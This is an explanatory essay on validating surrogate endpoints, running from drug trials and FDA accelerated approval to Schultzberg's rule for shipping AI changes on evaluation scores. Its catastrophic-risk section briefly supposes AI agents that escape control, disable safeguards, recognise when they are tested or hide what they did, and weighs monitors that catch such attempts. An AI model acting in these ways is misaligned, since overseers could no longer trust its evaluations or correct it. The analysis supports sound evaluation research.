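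Trial-level data don't rule out the paradox either, but they let researchers estimate how likely it is. In the blood-pressure example, if new drugs scatter around the line as the old ones did, a drug that lowers pressure by 3 points has about a 22% chance of increasing strokes. At the threshold of 7 points, the chance is 2.5%. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes earlier methods of this kind, which assume the effects in different trials follow a normal distribution, and develops measures for researchers who have only one earlier study.

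### What assessment bodies require

Regulators decide whether a drug may be sold, and other bodies then decide whether a health service should pay for it. Weir and Taylor (2022) report in *Informed decision‐making* that only 29 of 73 agencies that assess treatments for payers had guidance that specifically mentioned surrogates. A few had detailed statistical advice, and just one, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), gave numerical cut-offs.

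IQWiG applies its cut-offs to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation, rather than to the estimate itself:

| Lower end of the interval | Equivalent R² | IQWiG's verdict, as Weir and Taylor quote it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.72 or more | Highly reliable |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | Between 0.49 and 0.72 | Medium reliability |
| 0.7 or less | 0.49 or less | Not a valid surrogate |

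This rule is hard to meet. The six invented trials have a correlation of 0.90, but a standard approximation puts the confidence interval at 0.34 to 0.99, so the surrogate fails. Raising the lower end to 0.85 would take about 85 trials if the estimated correlation were 0.90, and about 15 if it were 0.95. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, one of the better surrogates in cancer research, falls in the middle grade because the lower end of its interval for R² was 0.67.

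A fixed cut-off is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it ignores the consequences of the decision. A health service might reasonably accept a weaker surrogate for a cheap drug in a fatal disease than for an expensive one in a mild disease. IQWiG itself treats the surrogate threshold effect as another option. NICE sets no minimum. It asks companies to show how the surrogate relates to the final outcome and to carry the uncertainty into their estimate of the drug's value, and in its technical guidance it prefers evidence from several trials. An Australian working group asked for the full regression results, including the trial-level R² and the threshold effect.

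Bodies that pay for drugs have a particular reason to care about the size of a treatment effect as well as its direction. Weir and Taylor describe a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals, in which 62% of the trials that used surrogates reported a positive result, against 37% of the others. The trials that used surrogates also reported treatment effects that were 28% to 48% larger on average. A payer that took such effects at face value would often pay too much, even for drugs that work.

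Regulators have been less strict about validation than these rules. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 FDA cancer approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. For 61% of them, the review found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival. Another 16% had a correlation of 0.7 or less, and only 5% had one consistently 0.85 or higher.

### Few trials and new kinds of drug

The trial-level approach treats each trial as one data point, so even a well-studied disease may provide only a dozen. *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* tested how much this matters by simulating data with a true trial-level R² of 0.90. With five trials of 60 patients each, the typical confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.00. Increasing each trial to 300 patients raised the lower end only to 0.50, and with ten trials of 100 patients it was 0.41. Although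 the simulated surrogate was very good, it would typically have just reached IQWiG's middle grade with five trials of 300 patients and failed in the other two cases.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) checks a surrogate by removing the effect on the final outcome from one trial at a time, predicting it from the other trials, and seeing whether the real effect falls inside the predicted interval. This test is easy to pass when there are few trials. If we leave out trial A from the blood-pressure example, the other five predict that its drug prevented about 3 strokes per 1,000 patients, but it actually caused one. The prediction still counts as correct because the interval runs from 4 extra strokes to more than 10 prevented. All six trials pass in this way.

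A more serious limit is that the new drug may not resemble the old ones. Treatments that patients receive after the trial can also change the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials from a period with few later treatments gave a trial-level R² of 0.98 for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. A later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues cite this as an example of how the growing number of effective later treatments may have weakened the surrogate. Under IQWiG's rule, progression-free survival would have gone from a highly reliable surrogate to an invalid one.

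A drug with a new mechanism could depart from the line even further, since it may have side effects that none of the earlier drugs had. Researchers can analyse each class of drug separately, but this leaves few trials in each class, while pooling all the classes can hide real differences between them. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) offers a compromise that estimates a separate relationship for each class but also uses data from the other classes. This helps when a class has two or three trials, but when it has none, the method has to assume that the new class differs from the existing ones about as much as they differ from each other.

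*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that conclusions about trial-level surrogacy depend on untestable assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated. Researchers have recently developed methods to make some of these assumptions explicit. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) estimate the chance of a surrogate paradox in a new study by allowing the relationship between S and T to deviate from that in the completed studies and calculating how often the treatment would then do harm. Someone still has to decide how large a deviation to allow, and earlier trials offer little guidance on this for the first drug of its kind.

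## Applying the surrogate tests to AI evaluations

Drug researchers may wait decades for a dozen trials that measured both the same surrogate and the same outcome. A company with a popular AI product can run a dozen such trials within weeks, because it can change the product at any time and has enough users to test each version. The trial-level method needs many trials, so it may suit AI products better than it suits medicine.

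For AI evaluations, the treatment is a change to an AI system, such as a new prompt or model. The surrogate is the system's score on an evaluation, and the outcome is what happens in use. A past change counts as one trial if the company measured its effects on both the score (α, as in the last section) and the outcome (β). Companies usually measure β with an *A/B test*, in which they give the new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who still have the old one.

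Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a company could skip the A/B test and rely on the evaluation. His main example is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. An AI judge reads a sample of the agent's replies and decides whether each one resolves the customer's problem under company policy. The outcome is whether the problem really is resolved, meaning the customer isn't passed to a human and doesn't come back within seven days.

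### Four claims about an evaluation

People who call an evaluation valid may mean any of four things:

| Level | What the evidence compares | What it would show for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | An AI judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on the same replies | The judge and human graders agree on which replies are good |
| Cross-system | Benchmark scores and people's ratings of various models | The models that score best are the ones that people prefer |
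| Unit | The surrogate and the outcome for the same user | Prentice's requirement holds for each user's score |
| Trial | Changes in the score and changes in the outcome | Changes that raised the score more also resolved more problems |

Developers mostly check whether an evaluation agrees with human graders or with rankings of models. Neither check is enough for a company to decide whether to ship a change. Suppose the judge agrees with human graders about every reply, and the company rewrites the prompt so that the agent explains each step in full. More replies are now correct and the judge rightly gives a higher score, but the service is worse because customers give up halfway through the long answers and ask for a human. Similarly, a benchmark that correctly ranks a 2026 model above a 2023 model may not help a company choose between this week's prompt and last week's, because the difference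 between the prompts is much smaller.

Schultzberg also proves that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent, so an evaluation can have either one without the other. One half of the proof uses a series of changes that each raise the score by 1 or 2 points. For each change, a coin toss decides whether a higher score helps or harms users. The total effect on the outcome is always exactly +1 or −1, so a change that raises the score by 2 points helps or harms by half a unit per point. Within any single A/B test, the whole effect goes through the score, which satisfies Prentice's criterion. But when a company sees the score rise by 2 points, there is still a 50% chance that the change harms users.

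Now suppose every change has the same effect on the outcome as on the score. Once the company has measured α, the effect on the score, it also knows β, the effect on the outcome. But Prentice's requirement fails. Each user's score is a noisy measurement, so knowing which version the user had still helps to predict that user's outcome.

A company can rarely check Prentice's requirement for this kind of evaluation. The score comes from a fixed set of test tasks and the outcome comes from real customers, so no single case has both a score and an outcome. The trial-level method avoids this problem because it needs only each change's effect on the score and its effect on the outcome.

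### Noise in the record of past changes

Both effects come with sampling error, since the company tests a limited number of replies and a limited number of customers. The errors make the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed R² = reliability of α × reliability of β × true R²

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the measured effects that comes from real differences between changes. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and sampling error adds 1, so the reliability of α is 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and sampling error adds another 0.09, which gives 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will see

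0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

It might then abandon a fairly good evaluation. Adding more past changes to the record wouldn't help, because the estimate would only converge on 0.24.

The remedy is to subtract the known error variances before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. On average, the uncorrected estimates were 0.37 too low and the corrected ones were 0.03 too high, but a single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

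The correction can go badly wrong when a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed some informal check. The check narrows the range of recorded scores, so subtracting the noise can remove too much variation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true R² is 0.6 but the corrected estimate is 1, which would mean a perfect surrogate. A statistician can fix the estimate if the company knows what the check was.

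Records of frontier models have the same gap, because models that do badly on their evaluations, like GPT-6.1 Astra, may never reach the public.

### A rule for shipping a change

With a good record, the company can choose the highest chance it will accept that a shipped change does no good. In the support example, the limit is 10%. If α is the measured rise in the score in percentage points, the best prediction of the change in the resolution rate, also in points, is

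0.05 + 0.093 × (α − 0.5)

The true effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22.

A 1-point rise in the score predicts a gain of about 0.1 points, but there is a 33% chance of no gain or a loss, so the company should run an A/B test. If the score rises by 2.94 points or more, that chance is at most 10%, and the company ships the change without a test. This threshold of 2.94 points is the surrogate threshold effect from the last section, with an allowance for error in the new score. If the score falls by 3.02 points or more, the company drops the change, because the chance that it would have helped is at most 10%.

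Under this rule, the company can decide on only 20% of its changes without an A/B test, shipping 14% and dropping 6%. It has to test the rest. About 5% of the changes it ships untested do no good, which is well inside the limit because many of the shipped changes are far above the threshold. If R² were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the threshold would be 4.84 points and the company could ship fewer than 3% of its changes untested.

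These figures also assume that the company knows the relationship exactly. When Schultzberg estimated the rule from simulated records of 100 changes, with a limit of 5%, one in five of the resulting rules broke the limit. With 400 changes per record, about one in 17 did.

### When the judge favours one version

An AI judge that makes the same kinds of mistake on both versions does little harm, because it shrinks every α by the same proportion and the company can allow for that. A judge that is more accurate on one version than on the other is a bigger problem.

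Suppose 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are, a real improvement of 2 points. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies and wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones, so the old version scores

0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

The new version writes in a different style, and the judge recognises only 87% of its good replies:

0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

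The 2-point improvement now looks like a quarter-point loss. Scoring more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

This is plausible because researchers have found that AI judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. A judge from the same family as the new model could report an improvement when the new model is actually worse. The remedy is to have people grade a sample of replies from both versions, so that the company can estimate the judge's accuracy on each. A single overall figure for agreement between the judge and human graders can hide the problem completely.

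A related mistake is to take the score and the outcome from the same conversations. An unusually easy batch of customers will then improve both, and the evaluation will seem to predict the outcome better than it does. When Schultzberg set the correlation between the errors in the score and the outcome to 0.5, the estimated R² averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.60. Of the changes shipped, 11.6% had no benefit, under a rule meant to hold that share to 10%.

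### Why the rule needs audits

Once the company starts using the rule, it stops collecting the evidence the rule depends on. It runs A/B tests only on changes that move the score by between −3.0 and +2.9 points. If large gains in the score stop helping customers, the company won't find out, because it ships those changes without measuring the outcome. Schultzberg shows that the results of the remaining A/B tests are compatible with any failure rate among the changes shipped untested, from 0% to 100%.

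He proposes picking at random some of the changes that the company would have shipped anyway, and running A/B tests on them as well. These *audit experiments* needn't delay the changes, because the company can ship each one and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

He tested the idea on a simulated company whose developers began, in the seventh round of changes, to find ways to raise the score that didn't help customers. From then on, once a change had raised the score by 2 points, any further rise went with a worse outcome. Without audits, the company kept shipping about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those shipped did no good, three times the promised rate. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests caught the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations. Auditing 40% of the changes that were about to ship caught it in 96%, typically three or four rounds after it began.

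An audit rate of 40% is high, and three or four rounds of harmful changes may be too many for some products. But no better rule was available once the problem had started, because every untested change then had at least a 21% chance of doing no good, whatever its score.

### A trial on headlines

All these numbers come from formulas and simulations. Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a news website showed readers different headlines for the same article. He had an AI judge rate, from 0 to 100, how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and compared the ratings with how often readers clicked.

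After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. The measurements were precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could ship without a test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes required an A/B test.

The exercise shows that the rule can fail safely. A company that had checked only how precisely the judge rated headlines would have thought its evaluation excellent. But we shouldn't generalize from this result to AI evaluations in general. Clarity ratings were an unpromising surrogate from the start, since people often click on a headline because it withholds something, and the changes were to headlines rather than to an AI system.

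### Patients who use a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial of chatbots for medical advice. Members of the public were asked to work out what might be wrong in a medical case and what to do about it, with or without a chatbot. When the models received the full case in a single message written by doctors, they identified the condition 95% of the time. People using the same models identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action, from self-care to going to hospital, 56% of the time, compared with 44% for people using them.

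Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, took the drop in diagnosis apart by making the test more realistic one step at a time:

| How the model was used | Condition identified | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| One complete message written by doctors | 95% | |
| One message written by patients | 83% | 12 |
| A conversation with patients' messages | 64% | 19 |
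| Real users reaching their own conclusions | 34% | 30 |

A better benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap. With conversations in patients' own words, the score would have been 64% instead of 95%. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the answers, such as whether they notice the right diagnosis and believe it. No collection of conversations can measure this, so researchers have to study users' decisions directly.

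Raman and colleagues don't expect the same split elsewhere. The 30 points are the remainder, so they include anything else that differed between the test and the trial. The split between the 12 and the 19 would also have been different if the researchers had made parts of the test realistic in a different order.

The trial is a strong reason not to take a benchmark score at face value, but it doesn't show whether a model with a higher score would help patients more. If users ignore half of what a chatbot tells them, a better chatbot might still help them somewhat, or might make no difference. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the trial with a range of models and compare the gains.

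Asking users what they think of an AI system is no substitute for measuring its effects. Raman and colleagues describe another study, in which AI advice led health workers to rethink which tests to order. The workers also preferred the notes they wrote with its help, but they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of each model's capability. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's jobs and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 such tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra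 tied for first place. Each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would hand a task over only if a model met all of them.

Epoch tested newer versions the next month. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. The index compares models with one another, so even first place doesn't show that a model's work is good enough to use.

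Both rounds compare models, so they provide evidence about cross-system validity. For a trial-level test, Epoch would have to compare each update's gain on the index with its gain on the work tasks, and it would need dozens of updates to learn much.

A single index also averages over very different skills. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, but trails it by 3 points on software engineering.

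"Real work" isn't a single outcome either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of professional tasks, which covers fields such as chip design, law and finance, but thought it poor at software engineering. Anyone validating a benchmark therefore has to say which kind of work it is meant to predict. The outcome can also be too broad. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) observes that models had matched industry experts on GDPval, an expensive benchmark of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. This is only weak evidence against the benchmark, because economic effects also depend on how fast firms adopt AI.

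### Catastrophic risk

A company can use these methods to learn whether its evaluations predict unresolved complaints. The methods work much less well for the harms that worry governments most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI system that escapes human control.

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of outcomes. Suppose a severe harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a new model halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a company would need about 470 million conversations with each model. It should expect about 47 severe harms from the old model and 24 from the new one, and the experiment would produce only one value of β. For a harm that kills thousands of people, nobody would let the experiment continue past the first case. If no model has yet caused the catastrophe, the measured β is zero for every release, regardless of how good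 the evaluation is.

The limit on the chance of a mistake would also have to be far stricter. A 10% chance of making a support agent slightly worse is tolerable, but the rule applies the same limit however large the harm. If the possible harm is a million times the benefit, a release makes sense only when the chance of that harm is below about one in a million. With that limit, the threshold in Schultzberg's example rises from 2.94 points to about 11, which only about one change in 800,000 would reach. The calculation also relies on the far tail of a bell curve that the company fitted to 200 past changes, too few to show whether the tail has the right shape.

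A new frontier model may also not come from the same population as earlier models. Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as past changes. In his example, one kind of change lowers both the score and the outcome by 3 units on average, and another kind raises both by 3. The score does not predict the outcome within either kind, yet R² is 0.81 when the two are pooled.

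This pattern could easily arise with AI models. If newer models score higher on hacking tests and attackers also do more damage with them, scores and damage will be strongly correlated across generations. That correlation wouldn't help a developer decide which of two versions of its next model is safer. A new model might also be the first that can recognise when it is being tested, in which case results from earlier models could be no guide.

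Sorting the changes into classes beforehand helps only if someone knows which classes matter. In Schultzberg's simulations, when an unidentified fifth of the changes followed a different relationship from the rest, the estimate of the pooled R² was still about right. But 26% of the shipped changes had no benefit, when the rate was supposed to be 10%.

Developers may also optimise for the test, on purpose or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. Outside evaluators can make this harder by keeping some of their tests secret. For an ordinary product, audits after release would catch problems the evaluation missed. For catastrophic risk, such an audit means releasing a possibly dangerous model to find out whether the evaluation was wrong. The audit might also fail, because an A/B test works only if the harm falls on the people who got the new version. If someone uses the new model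 to make a virus, people in both groups will catch it, and the comparison will show no difference.

### Outcomes that someone could count

Evaluators could instead try to predict lesser outcomes that are common enough to count and plausibly related to the catastrophe:

| Feared catastrophe | Outcome that someone could measure | What we would still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes human control | How often agents exceed their instructions in real use | Grave oversteps have the same causes as minor ones |
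| An agent disables its safeguards | Attempts that a separate monitor catches | The attempts that nobody catches are similar |
| A crippling cyberattack | Smaller break-ins that investigators trace to a model | The worst attackers use models as ordinary criminals do |
| A biological attack | How far volunteers get with a harmless stand-in task, with and without the model | Success carries over to the real task and to real attackers |

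Some of this work has begun for oversteps. OpenAI's comparison of simulated and real conversations was close to a trial-level test, but it covered only four releases, and any bias in its AI grader could have affected both the forecasts and the outcomes. The biological row has the advantage that researchers can run the experiment before release.

Each measured outcome is itself a surrogate, and two good surrogates in a row can make a bad one. Suppose that, across many model changes, the evaluation has a correlation of 0.7 with minor oversteps, and minor oversteps have a correlation of 0.7 with catastrophes. The correlation between the evaluation and catastrophes could then be as low as

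0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = −0.02

The correlation between the evaluation and catastrophes could also be as high as 1. If the evaluation's correlation with oversteps and the oversteps' correlation with catastrophes were both 0.9, the lowest possible value would be 0.62, which is much more reassuring. But we can measure only the first of these two correlations. For the second, we have to rely on an argument about how catastrophes happen.

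That argument could be wrong even about the direction. A more capable model might make fewer careless oversteps because it interprets its instructions better. It might also be more dangerous on the rare occasions when it ignores them, because it is better at hiding what it did. The number of oversteps would then fall while the risk of catastrophe rose, just as premature heartbeats became rarer while more patients died.

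Intermediate outcomes are more useful for rejecting evaluations than for certifying them. If a score can't predict how often agents exceed their instructions on everyday tasks, where there is plenty of data, a developer has little reason to trust it to predict an escape attempt.

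## Accelerated approval: approve first, confirm later

A regulator can act provisionally on a surrogate that hasn't been validated. Since 1992 the FDA has done this through *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In return, the company has to run a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether patients do benefit.

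### An answer to the AIDS epidemic

In 1988, protesters from the AIDS group ACT UP demanded that the FDA stop requiring placebo groups in trials of AIDS drugs and release promising treatments much faster. A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the agency announced it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on mid-stage trials.

The drug ddI was an early test of accelerated approval, as the activist Mark Harrington recounts in a history of the period (Harrington, 1996, *Access Versus Answers*). The FDA approved ddI in 1991 because patients who switched to it from AZT, the standard drug, had gained about 15 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood after eight weeks, while those who stayed on AZT had lost some. The gain was small, since healthy people have at least several hundred. Clinical results the next year showed a modest benefit, and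 the FDA's advisers voted 7 to 2 for the drug. BioWorld reported that the vote affirmed their earlier decision on CD4 counts.

The FDA turned this practice into a regulation in December 1992 with *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). One critic had complained that the draft let "belief rather than evidence" decide whether a drug works. The agency replied in the final rule that companies would still need well-controlled trials to prove the effect on the surrogate. But it conceded that whether a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit is "inevitably a matter of judgment". It cited the heart-rhythm drugs as a reason for caution, and expected to be persuaded only when the disease was particularly severe or the surrogate well supported.

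Some of the activists who had wanted speed soon wanted better evidence as well. The FDA had approved another drug, ddC, for use with AZT. In the one solid clinical study of ddC alone, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC as on AZT. Harrington writes that the manufacturer, Roche, promised follow-up studies but never did them. In June 1994, he and his allies asked the FDA not to invite an early application for Roche's next drug, saquinavir, which fewer than 300 patients had taken, all for less than six months.

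Other activists accused them of trying to destroy accelerated approval. But Roche doubled one of its trials to 3,000 patients, and Abbott ran a trial that Harrington's group had designed. In Abbott's trial, the drug ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, so the FDA could give it full approval straight away.

HIV treatment became the main success of accelerated approval. *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated approval* reports that all 30 HIV treatments approved this way met their requirements for later studies, though this is hard to reconcile with Harrington's account of ddC.

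### What a drug has to show

The current law is in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the FDA has to consider how severe and common it is and whether patients have other treatments. The agency has generally taken this to mean that the drug must address an unmet medical need. A drug only about as good as existing ones can still qualify if it works differently and might help patients who don't respond to the existing ones.

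The company then has to show, with substantial evidence from well-controlled trials, that the drug affects the surrogate. This is the same standard of proof as for any other approval. It also has to show that the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but for this the FDA may rely on weaker kinds of evidence as well, such as population studies and knowledge of how the disease works. The law doesn't specify a probability for "reasonably likely".

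The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) describes how the agency makes this judgement. The best support is trial-level evidence that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also help patients more. For rare diseases, where such trials seldom exist, the FDA relies more on understanding the biology. Showing that a drug has a biological effect isn't enough. For example, a fever drug lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection, but that doesn't predict any effect on the infection.

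The size and duration of the effect matter too. In sickle cell disease, the FDA has accepted a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1 gram per decilitre after 24 weeks as reasonably likely to predict that patients will feel or function better. It may ask for a larger effect if the drug could cause serious harm.

A company can also use an early clinical result in place of a surrogate. The FDA approved a treatment for boys with a rare brain disease based on how many were alive and free of major disability after two years. It required further studies to see whether the benefit lasted.

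### What the company owes afterwards

The drug's label has to describe the uncertainty about its benefits in the section that tells doctors what the drug is for. It should generally add that the approval may depend on a confirmatory trial. Before approval, the company must also send the FDA all the advertising it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval. After that period, it must submit new material at least 30 days before using it.

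The FDA must set the conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day of approval, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company then reports on the trial's progress about every six months. A 2022 reform allows the FDA to require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug, and it intends to do so in most cases. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains that, to count as under way, the trial must have begun enrolling patients, have a realistic completion date and be on course to meet it. Patients are less willing to risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug, so the FDA may require full enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that have to wait for an outbreak.

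The FDA's position is that companies should not use accelerated approval if a confirmatory trial would not be feasible, although the law lets the agency waive the trial if it publishes its reasons. Both of these FDA documents were still drafts in May 2026, as Anbil (2026) notes in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, but the route is in regular use. For example, the FDA (2026) gave accelerated approval to sevabertinib for one genetic type of advanced lung cancer in September 2026.

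When a confirmatory trial verifies the benefit, the FDA lifts the special requirements, which is called conversion to full or traditional approval. The trial usually measures a clinical endpoint in the same kind of patient, but neither is required. For HIV drugs, the FDA used to grant accelerated approval based on 24 weeks of reduced viral load and convert it based on 48 weeks. Companies developing cancer drugs often run the trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who are easier to recruit. Such a trial can confirm that the drug works, but if it fails, doctors still don't know whether the drug helps the patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

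### How often the benefit is confirmed

Between 1992 and 2021, the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of them converted to full approval, after a median of 3.2 years. Some of the trials for the other half were still running, so those approvals can't all be counted as failures.

These totals also combine very different periods. *Recent Trends in Medicaid Spending and Use of Drugs* counts each use of a drug separately. In its figures, 40% of accelerated approvals in the first decade were for HIV and 30% were for cancer. In 2020, 28 out of 30 were for cancer. The good record in HIV is therefore weak evidence of how the route performs now.

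The most careful study of recent approvals appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff used public records to identify 129 cancer *indications* (approved uses of a drug) that received accelerated approval between 2013 and mid-2023. They then looked at the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which had all had more than five years for a confirmatory trial. The results below come from the breakdown that Hayes (2024) gives in *Study*:

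| Position by mid-2023 | Indications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted, with better survival and quality of life | 7 | 15% |
| Converted, with better survival only | 7 | 15% |
| Converted, with better quality of life only | 6 | 13% |
| Converted, with neither | 9 | 20% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still waiting, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

The FDA converted 63% of the indications to regular approval, but trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of the indications. The conversion rate therefore overstates the route's success for patients.

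The difference arises because the FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. Across all 48 conversions in the larger group, 44% relied on progression-free survival and 40% on overall survival, according to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, a report from the American Association for Cancer Research. The FDA converted one approval even though the confirmatory trial was negative. None of the conversions up to 2020 relied on tumour shrinkage, a common basis for granting accelerated approval in the first place, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did.

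Among the approvals from 2013 to 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Some of the fall is probably due to the study ending in mid-2023, since a drug approved in 2017 couldn't have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by then. This cut-off can't explain the rise in conversion times, because it hides slow conversions and makes recent ones look quicker.

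Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite another analysis in which the average time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. That analysis includes much older drugs, and its later figure may be missing recent approvals that will take a long time to convert. I wouldn't conclude from either study that conversion is getting faster.

A cancer drug with regular approval doesn't necessarily have better evidence than one with accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study of approvals for adult cancers over two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates. Regular approval doesn't carry accelerated approval's duty to confirm the benefit, so a drug that isn't approved provisionally on a weak surrogate may instead be approved permanently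 on one.

### Counting drugs and counting years of life

Ágnes Benedict and colleagues estimated that early access gained cancer patients 263,000 years of life, which seems to contradict the *JAMA* study. They modeled this by estimating how many patients took each drug and using trial results to forecast how much longer those patients lived because the drug arrived early. Under different assumptions, the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 years.

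Patterson and colleagues (2024) compare the two studies in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* and prefer the model. They point out that the *JAMA* study gives every drug the same weight, however many people take it. Suppose the FDA approves ten drugs early. One goes to 50,000 patients and gives each an extra year of life, and the other nine go to 2,000 patients each and do nothing. Nine of the ten drugs have failed, but patients have gained 50,000 years of life.

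Both results are correct, and they are useful for different decisions. The total in years is the better guide to whether the FDA should have an early route, but it doesn't show that the FDA has set the right standard for that route. If the agency could have recognised the nine useless drugs from their small effects on the surrogate, it could have refused them, kept the whole gain and spared 18,000 patients the side effects.

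Each study also has its own weaknesses. Liu and colleagues counted a drug as beneficial only if it did significantly better than the comparison treatment. A drug can miss that standard because the trial was small, the comparison treatment was good, or patients in the comparison group switched to the new drug when their cancer grew. The life-years model assumes that trial results hold for patients in ordinary care. It also leaves out quality of life, and some of its forecasts are for drugs never shown to improve survival.

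Patterson and colleagues work at the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, though they report no specific funding for their article. Liu and colleagues belong to a research group at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital that Hayes describes as independent. Kesselheim was also one of the three advisers who resigned over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, so he was already a prominent critic of how the FDA used accelerated approval. These backgrounds are a reason to check both groups' assumptions, but the groups disagree mostly about what to count.

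### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of identical design because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. After analysing more data, the company announced that one had succeeded. In that trial, high-dose patients declined 22% less than the placebo group, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

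The drug had a similar effect on the surrogate in both trials, removing more than half of the amyloid, but its effects on patients went in opposite directions. Biogen said this was because fewer patients in the failed trial had received the full dose for long enough. That was possible, but testing it required another trial.

In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voted no, and the other was uncertain. FDA officials had told the committee that they were not treating amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy. Seven months later, the agency granted accelerated approval using amyloid as a surrogate, and three advisers resigned.

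As Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out, the decision was odd because the FDA used a surrogate to get round a disappointing result from stronger evidence. A surrogate is useful when nobody yet knows the clinical outcome. Here, trials with more than 3,000 patients had measured that outcome directly, and the advisers had found the results inadequate.

The case for approval was that Alzheimer's is a terrible disease, no available drug slowed it, and the trials conflicted rather than clearly showing no effect. Another amyloid drug, lecanemab, later slowed patients' decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, although the benefit was again less than half a point on the 18-point scale. This result makes the FDA's view of amyloid look better than it did in 2021, but it doesn't show that aducanumab worked. Aducanumab also had risks. Brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in about 40% of patients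 on the high dose, usually without symptoms, compared with 10% on placebo.

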